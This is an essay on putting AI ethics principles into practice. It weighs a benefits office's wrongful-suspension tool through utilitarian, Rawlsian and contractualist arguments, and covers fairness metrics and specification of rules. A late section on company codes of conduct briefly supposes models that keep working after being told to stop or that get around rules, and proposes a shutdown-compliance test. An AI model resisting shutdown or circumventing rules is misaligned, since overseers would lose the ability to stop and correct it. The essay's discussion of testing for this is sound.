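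In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that practitioners had begun to engage with the people who label data, though often with friction. But a team can easily consult labellers about label quality without asking what the work pays or what it exposes them to.

People whom a system wrongly flags are harder to include, because nobody knows who they are until it happens. They have no association to speak for them, and before launch they appear only as an error rate. The benefits tool is right about 99.98% of claimants but still wrongly flags 20 people. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) treats the choice of an acceptable error rate as an ethical decision, because whoever sets it accepts that some innocent people will be accused. Before it buys the tool, the office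 should therefore list these 20 people separately and describe what a suspension does to them.

The office also cannot rely on appeals to find them later. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses submissions to a policy consultation, points out that some people lack the ability or resources to challenge a decision. Several submissions proposed class actions, and others wanted to let lawyers or outside groups bring a challenge on someone's behalf. If the office counts only successful appeals, it will miss the claimants who were too ill or too frightened to appeal.

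An organisation cannot consult everyone on such a list, so it has to decide whose interests to examine most closely. The 100,000 who save time come first if it ranks groups by size, but the 20 come first if it ranks them by how much each person stands to lose. Either ranking can be defended as treating people as equals, and moral philosophers disagree about which one actually does.

### What equal respect could mean

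Utilitarians respect people equally by giving the same weight to everyone's welfare and adding it up. Dividing 16,667 hours among 20 people gives about 833 hours each, or 21 weeks of full-time work. Measured in hours alone, the tool is worth having if a wrongful suspension is less bad than 833 hours of form-filling. A careful utilitarian would count welfare rather than hours. Ten minutes hardly matters to anyone, while a missed rent payment can lead to eviction, so the tool could easily do more harm than good.

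The problem with summing is that the answer depends on how many people save time. If the tool served a million claimants and still made only 20 mistakes, the break-even point would rise to about 8,333 hours for each suspended person, or four years of full-time work. With enough users, tiny savings could outweigh almost any harm to the 20. Somebody also has to decide how many saved minutes make up for a missed rent payment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that summing carries a greater risk of conflict than a contractualist approach, unless people are willing to let a small group decide how to weigh everybody's preferences. Here that group would be the office and its supplier.

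Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the choosers know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own wealth, talents, race or religion. Because each chooser could turn out to be anyone in the society, each has a selfish reason to care about everyone. Rawls designed the veil for choosing the principles behind a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and property law, so using it to judge a piece of software extends it beyond its original purpose.

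The result depends on whether the choosers may use probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that each chooser had an equal chance of being anyone. A chooser would then compare a nearly certain saving of ten minutes with a 1 in 5,000 risk of suspension, and would accept the tool if a suspension were less bad than losing 5,000 times ten minutes, or about 833 hours. This is the same threshold that utilitarianism gives. Rawls's choosers instead pick the option with the best worst outcome (the "maximin" rule). With the tool, the worst outcome is losing one's income by mistake. Without it, the worst outcome is spending ten more minutes on a form, if caseworkers make no such mistakes. A chooser who applied maximin to the tool would therefore reject it.

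Rawls's own principles are more complex than that. One of them allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Benefit claimants are mostly among the least advantaged, so a follower of Rawls would compare their prospects under the whole benefits system with and without the tool. The tool might even satisfy this principle if the office used the money the tool saved to raise everyone's payments.

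Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement can't bind anybody. Rawls's defenders reply that the veil is meant to help people work out what their own convictions about fairness imply, not to create obligations. The office therefore can't tell a suspended claimant that she is bound to accept the tool because she "would have agreed" to it.

In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, people know their own circumstances, rather than reasoning behind a veil of ignorance, and want to be able to justify their conduct to each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong on this view if it is ruled out by any principles for general conduct that nobody could reasonably reject. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar test to define an ethically acceptable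 system.

To apply the test, the office must first state the principle it is acting on, perhaps "an office may suspend payments on an automated match alone if this saves other claimants time". It then asks how the principle would burden each person, and how each alternative would burden others. A suspended claimant may lose the money for her rent and food. If the office dropped the tool, no other claimant would lose more than ten minutes. Her complaint is far stronger than any other claimant's, and the others can't combine their complaints, because each person may object only on their own behalf. She can therefore reasonably reject the principle.

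In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) retells an example of Scanlon's that makes the ban on adding up different people's complaints attractive. Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes and upset millions of viewers. Most people think somebody should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching.

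People may also object to how a burden is allocated. A claimant can object to a rule that allocates burdens by race even if a random rule would burden just as many people, because the racial rule fails to respect her as a person. If the benefits tool were quicker to suspend people with foreign surnames, they could object to that as well as to losing money.

The comparison also depends on what would happen without the tool. If caseworkers wrongly suspended 30 people a year when they did the job by hand, dropping the tool would not protect claimants. People on both sides would have equally serious complaints, and it would seem strange to ignore how many there were on each side.

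### Objections to comparing people one by one

The best-known difficulty for Scanlon is whether the number of people affected should matter. In a case based on an article by John Taurek, the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and one swimmer on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each swimmer has the same complaint against being left to drown. If complaints can't be added together, the fairest policy might be to toss a coin. Many contractualists reply that the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and that the other four could then object that a coin toss treats them as if they weren't there. Philosophers still argue about whether this reply adds complaints together after all. If the reply works, it also favours a tool that wrongly suspends 20 people over a manual process that wrongly suspends 30.

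Derek Parfit's cases are more troubling because the burdens are unequal. In one, a woman called Blue and up to a million other people will all die at 30. Somebody can either let Blue alone live to 70 or let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Blue's 40 extra years are worth more than any one person's five, so comparing people one by one favours saving her the 40 years. Parfit considers this conclusion clearly false. He would let people combine their claims but give stronger claims to those who are worse off. Some contractualists instead accept the conclusion, because they think combining claims would bring back the extreme demands of utilitarianism.

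Parfit's objection has force when each of the many people would gain something substantial. Saving ten minutes is a much smaller benefit than gaining five years of life, and the suspended claimants are also worse off than the people who save time, so his own view would probably favour the claimants too. But if the tool delivered emergency payments a week earlier to 100,000 people who had run out of food, refusing to add their gains together would be much harder to defend.

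### Judging complaints before or after the harm

At the start of the year, nobody knows which claimants the tool will wrongly suspend. Each of the 100,000 can expect to save ten minutes and faces, on average, a 1 in 5,000 risk of temporarily losing her income. A complaint about that risk is much weaker than a complaint about an actual suspension. Philosophers call a judgement made in advance *ex ante* and one made in hindsight *ex post*.

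Judging only in hindsight would rule out many ordinary activities. In any large city, careful drivers will sometimes kill a pedestrian through bad luck. The victim's complaint is stronger than anyone's complaint about having to walk, so it seems an ex post contractualist must ban driving. On the ex ante view, which judges in advance, each resident's benefits from cars may outweigh the tiny risk to them. Scanlon took the ex post view in his 1998 book but has since moved away from it, and most contractualists now prefer the ex ante view or some mixture of the two.

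In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) sets out the best argument for judging in advance, which comes from the philosopher Johann Frick. In Frick's example, a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest complaint in advance | Strongest complaint in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child lives, with one leg paralysed | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
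| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 children known by name die | Certain death | Death |

A doctor who cared only about one particular child would choose vaccine 2 over vaccine 1. The same is true for every other child, so the doctor can tell each family that she did what was best for their child. Frick thinks vaccine 3 differs from vaccine 2 in an important way, because only vaccine 3 sacrifices particular children whom the doctor could name. We overlook this difference if we judge in hindsight that vaccine 2 is almost as bad because about 1,000 children die either way.

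If everyone faces the same risks and gains, judging in advance gives the same answer as summing, and the benefits tool again passes whenever a suspension does less harm than losing 833 hours. But risks are rarely equal. If all 20 mistakes fall on the 1,000 claimants with irregular earnings, their risk is 1 in 50, and the tool is worth it to them only if a suspension does less harm than losing 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours. The other 99,000 face no risk. The office could accurately quote an average risk of 1 in 5,000, even though no claimant faces that risk.

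Rüger also objects to Frick with a case in which doctors know vaccine 3 will fail for exactly 1,000 children with a certain gene but have lost the list of names. As far as anybody can tell, each child's risk is now 1 in 1,000, so the ex ante view permits the vaccine. But the same kind of children will die for the same reason, and it seems odd that losing a list could make this acceptable. Rüger concludes that contractualists should keep a modified ex post view.

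Steuwer would rather keep the ex ante view and change what counts as the risk. In one example he uses, a dust cloud will kill the one Californian who has a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who this is, but the person already exists and is certain to die, and so has a full complaint in advance. If a truly random wheel in the sky picked the victim instead, nobody would have a full complaint in advance, because nobody would be certain to die until the wheel stopped. The philosopher Michael Otsuka, who devised both cases, thinks the risk to the Californians is equally unacceptable in each.

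The benefits tool is more like the dust cloud than the wheel, because it will almost certainly suspend a claimant whose file already contains somebody else's wages. On Steuwer's view, she can object to that near-certainty even though neither she nor the office knows about the error. Frick would permit a vaccine when finding out whom it would harm was too expensive, but the office can afford to find out. It could run the tool on existing files with the suspensions switched off and have caseworkers check the matches.

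Two ambulance cases from Frances Kamm show why agreeing to a risk in advance does not settle how a person should be treated later. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed, but would still let a driver brake for a pedestrian in front of her, even if her five patients would die as a result. Similarly, a claimant might accept a small chance of error in return for a simpler form. If the office then stops her payments because of wages that belong to someone else, it has to restore them once she phones with proof, even if the odds she accepted were fair.

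The office could improve on the tool by having a caseworker check each file it flags before suspending anyone. Suppose the tool flags 200 files a year, including the 20 mistaken ones, and each check takes an hour. The checks would take 200 hours a year, or about seven seconds for each of the 100,000 claimants. If the checks caught most of the mistakes, utilitarians, followers of Rawls and both kinds of contractualist would all have reason to prefer adding them. They disagree about how much harm an office may accept when no such fix is available, but such cases are probably rarer than organisations suggest.

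### Whom organisations ask, and when

All these comparisons depend on knowing how bad a suspension is for the person suspended, and people who have never claimed benefits aren't good at guessing what claimants think. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom across three studies. In the first two, participants used a 100-point scale to show whether they preferred a public servant or an AI program that would decide claims faster but wrongly reject more people. Some answered for themselves, and others predicted how the other group, claimants or non-claimants, would answer.

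In each country, claimants were about six points less willing than non-claimants to accept the AI program. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the American survey and 4.2 in the British one, even though the British participants earned extra money for accurate predictions. British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers with no significant error. Knowing a claimant, or having once claimed other benefits, did not noticeably improve non-claimants' predictions.

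These gaps are small, and the choices were hypothetical. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes the result as non-recipients overestimating claimants' trust in AI, although the prediction task measured willingness to let AI decide, which is not quite the same as trust. The society's summary also says that a right of appeal slightly increased trust, but in the study itself, telling British participants about such a right had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. Claimants may reasonably expect an appeal to take weeks, longer than they can wait.

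In the third survey, which is more directly relevant to the benefits tool, American participants chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, while the two groups differed much less over wrongful rejections. An office run by non-claimants could therefore overestimate how much claimants want a faster process, and so overestimate the tool's benefits.

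Developers also differ from the wider public in the values they prioritize. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked a representative sample of Americans, crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners to pick the five most important of twelve values. The public chose safety most often, at 76%, and over 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often than the public did. But when asked about particular settings, such as a bank's loan system, practitioners rated the values as less important on average than the public did.

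Part of the difference comes from who the practitioners were. Women and Black respondents rated most values more highly, but they made up only 40% and 2.2% of practitioners, compared with 52% and 15% of the public sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings. Practitioners were also twice as likely to be liberal, which explains about 27% of the difference over fairness. Most of them answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of their profession. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) adds that the survey revealed little about why people ranked the values as they did.

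Developers should not simply adopt the public's ranking. The public was almost evenly split between fairness and performance, so a vote would not have protected fairness. A poll also counts everyone equally, however much they have at stake, so it has the same weakness as summing. Only about a fifth of Dong and colleagues' representative sample were claimants, so the average mostly reflected people with no claim at risk. Jakesch and colleagues suggest using such surveys more modestly, with guidelines that require practitioners to justify any choice that goes against a widely held preference.

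Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, and 26 of these organisations recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance power over decisions. Practitioners in the survey mostly had other reasons. 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48% wanted a more usable product, while 11% wanted to give some control to the people their system affected.

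Such control was also unlikely because the most common methods, prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), happen after somebody has decided what the system is for. Kallina and colleagues also interviewed ten practitioners, none of whom had worked out a system's purpose together with its users or other affected people. One practitioner had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but the managers cared only about bad publicity. Ten interviews can't establish how common this is, but they help explain why practitioners who knew about affected non-users so rarely involved them.

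### When consultation adds moral weight

Scanlon's test concerns what people *could* reasonably reject, so asking a panel of claimants cannot by itself show whether a policy passes. Ten claimants who like the benefits tool can't consent on behalf of 20 others who would lose their rent money because of it. A panel might also object to a policy when every alternative would be worse for somebody else. Consultation matters morally when it brings out objections that the office had missed or underestimated, while the office still has time to act on them. By consulting claimants, the office also treats them as people who are owed reasons.

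Suppose the office signs the contract, then shows a prototype to some regular users and asks whether the letters are easy to read. Their advice may well improve the letters. If the office then announces that it developed the tool "together with claimants", it is using their help as cover for the suspensions, which it never asked them about.

The office could instead start consulting people before it decides whether to buy anything. It can't know who next year's 20 victims will be, but it can invite people whose payments it has wrongly stopped before, pay them for their time and tell them how many mistakes it expects. They might explain that a suspension on a Friday leaves a family without food for the weekend. If the office then keeps paying until a caseworker has checked the file, the consultation has changed what happens to the people with the most to lose.

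An office may sometimes be right to go ahead despite objections. A city that consults welfare recipients, as Amsterdam did about its screening system, doesn't have to give them a veto over every design, but it owes them an answer to their strongest objection. Telling someone who has lost her income by mistake that most residents were in favour doesn't answer hers.

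## Turning a principle into a requirement that a system can fail

A benefits office that decides to treat claimants with respect still has to tell its caseworkers and its software supplier what to do. That principle, like the bank's "we value transparency", is too vague for any system to fail it. In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson described how people can make such a principle more definite, a process he called specification.

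### Specification as Richardson described it

Richardson wanted an alternative to two older methods. People can rarely deduce what to do from a principle as general as "be just", and he thought that weighing principles by intuition was arbitrary. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, explains that Richardson set three conditions for one norm to specify another:

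- Anything that satisfies the specific norm also satisfies the general one, if we treat both as having no exceptions.
- The specific norm adds substance, such as who must act, when, where, how or towards whom. Creating an exception is not enough.
- These additions are relevant to the general norm.

For example, "respect patients' autonomy" becomes more specific if it requires doctors to follow the instructions that patients wrote while competent, once those patients can no longer decide for themselves.

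The conditions can also show that a rule is bad. The bank's rule on loan refusals adds a person (a named member of staff), a deadline (ten days) and required content (the main reasons). A letter that arrives on the third day and gives the main reason as "bureau score below cut-off 4B" would satisfy the rule, but the applicant still couldn't understand the decision or respond to it, so the rule doesn't meet Richardson's first condition. The bank should also require the reasons to be in words the applicant can act on.

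A rule to explain refusals "unless this costs more than £20" would fail in another way, because the "unless" clause only creates an exception. The bank may have a good argument for the exception, but that argument is based on its budget. The bank should therefore defend the clause as a limit on transparency rather than as an interpretation of it.

Richardson thought that specification could often settle conflicts between principles too. When a patient refuses a treatment that would help, respecting autonomy seems to conflict with beneficence. Doctors can specify both principles further, for example by considering whether the patient is competent and whether the benefit is large and certain, until the two no longer conflict. Once people have specified their norms well enough for a situation, he wrote, "it will be sufficiently obvious what ought to be done".

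Critics such as the bioethicist Robert Veatch reply that specification hides a ranking, because anyone who narrows autonomy to make room for beneficence has already decided which matters more in that kind of case. They are right that specification still requires a choice, but it puts that choice in writing before the patient arrives, so other people can dispute it.

Furlan also thinks Richardson contradicts himself, since a specified norm is supposed both to satisfy the original norm and to change its content. The bank's rule suggests how to resolve this. The ten-day limit changes what staff have to do, but the bank can still use the original principle to tell that "cut-off 4B" is a bad explanation. This works only if the bank keeps the principle alongside the rule.

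### From a principle to a consequence

Richardson's conditions concern what a norm means, but an organisation also needs to know when it has broken one. It can derive a duty from the principle, choose a measure for that duty, and set a threshold and a consequence for crossing it, recording its reason for each step. The benefits office might do this for claimants whose payments it stops by mistake.

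| Level | What the office writes | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Claimants are entitled to answer a suspicion against them | It follows from respect for autonomy, which the office's guideline promises |
| Duty | When a claimant proves that a match is mistaken, restore her payments promptly | Her answer does her little good if the money comes after her rent is due |
| Measure | Working days from the arrival of her proof until the full amount reaches her account | She needs money she can spend, and a caseworker may close the file days earlier |
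| Threshold | Two working days, in every case | Former claimants said they could buy food for about three days; an average would hide the family that waited a month |
| Consequence | A late case triggers a same-day emergency payment; three in a month switch off automatic suspensions until the director approves a restart | The payment protects the claimant, and the switch-off gives managers a reason to fix the cause |

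With only the duty, caseworkers and claimants could argue indefinitely about what "promptly" means. Adding a measure would give the office a monthly chart, but nobody would have to act on it. Even with a threshold, managers could miss the target every month and report it as "work in progress" unless missing it had a consequence.

Staff can use the recorded reason to check later whether the requirement still works. If a new group of claimants has money for only one day, anyone who reads the reason can see that the two-day limit is too long for them. Without the reason, "two working days" looks arbitrary, and the next manager under pressure may change it to five.

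Before adopting a requirement, the office should also describe a realistic system that would fail it. If nobody can think of one, the requirement is still only a principle. In this case, a system that restores payments only in the next monthly run would fail.

Developers seem to want this much detail. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, built an online tool that connects ethical principles to the stages of software development, and asked practitioners at American self-driving car companies to try it. The practitioners found it relevant to their work but asked for more precise instructions and examples. Only nine people answered a survey sent to 40 companies, so this is weak evidence.

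### An example from defence

In *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) set out the most detailed recent method for deriving requirements from principles. They designed it for defence organisations and illustrate it with the UK Ministry of Defence's AI principles. The ministry sponsored the research, and Taddeo sits on its ethics advisory board.

Taddeo and colleagues want an independent ethics board to turn principles into requirements. It would include experts in AI, military ethics and law, along with representatives of the armed forces, technology companies, civil society and organisations such as the International Committee of the Red Cross. They want the board to be independent partly because insiders may choose whichever reading of a principle is most convenient. They also want to prevent "ethics devolution", in which an institution leaves hard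 moral choices to employees who lack the expertise or resources to make them. Board members would argue for their own positions, consider everyone else's interests and look for rules whose effects all of them could accept as fair.

The board starts by dividing the system's life into stages. The suggested model has six: procurement, design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. For each stage the board lists the steps, the people accountable and the ethical risks. With too few stages the board will overlook risks, and with too many the guidelines become unmanageable.

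Next, it interprets each principle for each stage. Taddeo and colleagues compare AI principles to constitutional ones, which judges also have to apply to cases that the text doesn't mention. They considered five methods that judges use:

| Method | What the judge relies on | Why they rejected or chose it for AI principles |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | The exact words | Can defeat the aim of the principle |
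| Contextual | The surrounding text | Same problem |
| Historical | What the legislators intended | No legislature passed the principles |
| Comparative | How other courts read similar principles | No tradition of interpretation exists yet |
| Teleological | The purpose, including the values and rights the principle protects | Chosen, because it aims at a useful effect |

Their main example is the ministry's principle of "human-centricity" at the procurement stage. The principle states that everyone a military AI system affects, including "targets of military action", must be treated with respect, and that the ministry should make the effects on people as positive as possible while taking account of military necessity. Taddeo and colleagues suggest four requirements that a project might have to meet before it moves on to design:

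- an analysis of the ethical risks, with an effective plan to reduce them;
- a cost–benefit analysis that demonstrates the system's military or organisational value and shows that any breaches of rights would be proportionate;
- an analysis showing that the system is more sustainable than the alternatives;
- evidence that the supplier has effective transparency policies, can trace how its system was made and works, and has no record of withholding information.

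Finally, the board decides how strictly to apply each requirement. It can use what the legal philosopher Robert Alexy calls a conditional precedence relation, in which one principle prevails under some conditions and another under others. Poor traceability could make it hard to hold anyone responsible for either a supply system or a weapon, but the results would be much worse with the weapon. The board should therefore apply the traceability requirement more strictly to the weapon.

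No real board produced these requirements, and Taddeo and colleagues leave the organisation to work out how to verify them. As they stand, most require a document. A project team could write a risk analysis for almost any system, and the system would fail only if somebody with authority judged the plan ineffective.

The board could complete the requirement by adding tests. For software that recommends targets, it might pick 50 past recommendations at random and ask the supplier to show which data and which version of the model produced each one. A single failure would stop the purchase. For software that orders uniforms, tracing 45 out of 50 orders might be enough, with three months to fix the rest. Both systems would face the same requirement, but the threshold would be stricter for the targeting software because an untraceable error would be worse in a weapon.

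### Moral choices inside the method

In a companion article, *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) point out that people who write such guidance make moral choices that can look administrative. The article discusses the stages of the lifecycle, the choice of stakeholders, accountability, auditing and transparency, several of which affect the human-centricity example.

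The choice of stages determines which questions people ask. Taddeo and colleagues added procurement to an existing five-stage model that began with design. Under the original model, a board could have improved a weapon's software at every stage without considering whether the armed forces should buy it.

The membership of the board matters even more. Civil society and the Red Cross are there to represent noncombatants, but nobody on the suggested minimum list speaks for enemy soldiers, whom the ministry's principle explicitly includes. Inviting them is impractical, but the board could ask one member to argue their case, for example against a system that makes it harder for them to surrender. Secrecy also limits the discussion, since people can't judge a system they know little about.

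The requirements also reflect a view about how to weigh harm. A cost–benefit analysis adds up gains and losses, so it leans towards the utilitarian side of the dispute over ten-minute savings and lost rent money. The ministry's text partly supports this approach, because it describes a system as potentially unethical when its harms to people outweigh its benefits. A contractualist on the board would want a separate requirement to consider the person with the most to lose.

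Some of the balancing also happens before the balancing step. Taddeo and colleagues take the purpose of human-centricity to include weighing respect for people against military necessity. A board that adopts this reading has already let necessity limit respect, and may let it do so again when setting thresholds. It would be clearer to interpret respect first and separately record any limits that necessity places on it.

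Blanchard and colleagues also criticize existing American guidance. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon body that helps the armed forces adopt commercial technology, gives its teams worksheets with questions such as whether they have identified the stakeholders. The worksheets contain no criteria for a good answer, so a team that lists only its own generals can answer yes.

### Fairness in numbers

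Engineers can measure fairness, but that may not make it easier to specify. They can measure it in several ways, and a system that passes one test may have to fail another.

Suppose the benefits office buys a screen that selects claims for investigation, and tests it on 1,000 claimants under 30 and 1,000 older ones. In the younger group 200 people have undeclared income, and in the older group 100 do. In both groups, the screen catches 60% of these people and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

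| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 200 | 100 |
| True cases flagged (60%) | 120 | 60 |
| Honest claimants flagged (10%) | 80 | 90 |
| Total flagged | 200 | 150 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 120/200 = 60% | 60/150 = 40% |

The screen makes errors at the same rate for younger and older claimants, but its flags are usually right for the younger group and usually wrong for the older one.

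Better programming wouldn't remove this fault. A group's ratio of correct to wrong flags equals its ratio of true cases to honest claimants, multiplied by the catch rate and divided by the rate of wrongful flags. For younger claimants that is 200/800 × 60/10, or 1.5 correct flags for every wrong one. For older claimants it is 100/900 × 60/10, or about 0.67. If two groups have different proportions of true cases, a screen with equal error rates will have unequal precision, provided it catches some true cases and flags some honest people.

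Each measure expresses a different moral claim.

| What the office could make equal | Result for under 30s and for older people | The moral claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of wrongful flags | 10% and 10% | Honest people should run the same risk of investigation, whatever group they belong to |
| Catch rate | 60% and 60% | People who break the rules should be equally likely to face the consequences |
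| Precision | 60% and 40% | A flag should be equally strong evidence against anyone |
| Share of the group flagged | 20% and 15% | Groups should carry an equal share of the burden of investigation |

An older claimant could object that caseworkers treat her flag as seriously as a younger person's, although it is much weaker evidence. The office could respond by flagging older people only when the signs are stronger. Suppose it then flags 60 older claimants, 36 of them true cases. Precision rises to 60%, the same as in the younger group, but the screen now catches only 36% of true cases among older people. It wrongly flags just 24 of the 900 honest older claimants, or 2.7%, so an honest younger claimant is nearly four times as likely to face an investigation as an honest older one. The younger claimant could reasonably object that her age counts against her.

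An engineer can calculate all these figures, but which claimant has the better objection depends on what happens after the flag. If the office suspends payments on a flag alone, precision matters a lot, because most of the older people it suspends will be innocent. If a caseworker checks every file first, and knows that flags are weaker evidence against older people, unequal precision does less damage. The main complaint is then the risk of an unwelcome investigation, which equal rates of wrongful flags address better. If the screen offered extra help instead of an investigation, the catch rate would matter most, because it would show whether people who need help have an equal chance of getting it.

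The office also needs to check its counts of true cases. If it used to investigate younger claimants more often, its files will record more undeclared income among them, and the difference between the groups may partly reflect where investigators looked. An office that distrusts its records for this reason has more reason to compare the share of each group flagged, which doesn't depend on those records.

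A screen that wrongly flagged half of all honest claimants in each group would also have equal error rates, so the office needs to limit the error rate as well as compare it between groups. It might require that the screen flag no more than 5% of honest claimants in any age group. The screen in the example fails that requirement in both groups.

Blanchard and colleagues warn that organisations that measure compliance only in numbers are likely to comply superficially. The benefits office could sensibly also interview some of the 170 people wrongly flagged and ask how the investigation affected them.

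### Settling conflicts in advance

Most organisations have several requirements, and some will conflict. An organisation can decide beforehand whether to resolve these conflicts by ranking principles, setting thresholds or leaving each case to someone's judgement.

A lexical ranking, the strictest kind, requires people to satisfy the highest principle completely before they consider the next, as a dictionary sorts words by the second letter only when the first letters match. Rawls ordered his two principles of justice this way, and the bioethicist Tristram Engelhardt put autonomy above beneficence. Veatch proposed a partial ranking, in which principles that don't depend on consequences come before those that do. A lexical ranking is predictable and hard to bargain away, but the smallest gain on the top principle outweighs any loss on the lower ones. A benefits office that ranked accuracy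 above speed would have to delay everyone's payments for a month to prevent one more error.

Thresholds avoid this by making a principle decisive only until a set level is met. The office could require a wrongful-flag rate below 5% and choose the fastest screen that meets it, though someone would still have to justify the 5% figure.

The philosopher W. D. Ross, whose work influenced modern principlism, relied mainly on judgement to weigh conflicting duties. He held that a duty such as keeping promises always counts in favour of an act, but that a weightier duty can override it in a particular case without cancelling it. If a caseworker breaks an appointment to deal with an emergency, she still owes the claimant she was due to meet an apology and a new time. Judgement can deal with situations nobody foresaw, but outsiders can't easily predict or check it.

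AI companies now face the same choice when they write guidelines for how their models, as well as their staff, should behave. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bans certain actions outright, and the company asked for public feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview with Reuters (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

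Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than get around the rules. A model can clearly fail requirements like these. For example, testers could order it to stop in the middle of 1,000 different tasks and count how often it carried on.

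OpenAI relies more on judgement. Its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, has had five main values since October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style.

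The companies differ only in degree. OpenAI still sets firm safety boundaries and a "chain of command" that determines whose instructions prevail. Developers direct applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model within the developers' limits. The values matter most where these rules don't settle what the model should do.

It is harder to show that a model has failed a value such as care, which Newsroom America describes as attending to the circumstances of the people affected and doing work they can rely on. OpenAI could collect difficult cases, ask a varied panel to judge the model's answers and set a minimum approval rate. The cases would need to be harder than many of the Spec's new examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already support the answers to those examples, so they give little guidance when values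 conflict. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters reporting, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully meet the new Spec and is exploring new training methods.

Neither approach settles every conflict between people. Suppose a manager at the benefits office tells a model to suspend payments to 500 claimants without checking their files. Putting human control first protects the manager's ability to stop the model, but it gives the claimants no control, even though they are human too. OpenAI's chain of command doesn't include them either, though the value of care covers them. An office that uses either company's model would still need its own rule that a caseworker must check the file before any payment stops.

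### Why no set of rules is complete

Some philosophers think that written rules, however carefully specified, can never fully capture morality. Furlan defends this view, known as the uncodifiability thesis. It goes back at least to Aristotle, who compared ethics to medicine and navigation, where practitioners have to consider what suits the occasion.

Whether an act is kind, for example, depends on ordinary facts, such as what somebody said and who heard it, but no list of such facts picks out all kind acts and only those. Telling a friend the truth about her work may be kind, but it may be cruel on the morning of her father's funeral. The philosopher John McDowell concluded that for any code people write, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong, even to those who wrote it and haven't changed their minds.

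The bank's rule has this problem. A letter that gives detailed reasons for a refusal normally helps the applicant. But suppose she lives with a violent partner who opens her post. A letter that mentions the savings account she opened in order to leave him would put her in danger. The bank can add a clause about unsafe addresses, but then it needs another for applicants who can't read, and another for those whose relatives manage their money.

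Furlan argues that adding clauses in this way eventually produces something like the American tax code, which he puts at 70,000 pages. New clauses conflict and need further clauses to reconcile them. Rules also need interpretation, and any rules for interpreting them would need interpretation too. He concludes that principles are either too vague to help or too numerous to use, and that people should rely more on perception and good judgement.

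Among opponents of the thesis, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the difficulty shows only that humans have limited powers to write such rules, not that no complete code could exist. Furlan answers that the possible combinations of facts may be infinite. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, also opponents, argue that if no pattern connected kind acts, people couldn't learn to apply the word "kind" to new cases. Defenders of the thesis can accept that there is a pattern but deny that anyone can state it as a finite rule. Onora O'Neill and Roger Crisp say that all principles leave something open, so people who believe in principles can accept the thesis and admit that applying them takes judgement.

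For an organisation, O'Neill and Crisp's position is enough. A speed limit doesn't capture everything about careful driving, since a motorist can drive dangerously below it, but it gives the police and other road users a definite standard to point to. Furlan doubts that people who begin to specify rules can find a good place to stop, but an office can stop once it has covered the serious failures it can foresee, because it is trying to protect claimants, not write down all of ethics. If the office relied on judgement alone, a claimant would have no way to prove that it had treated her badly.

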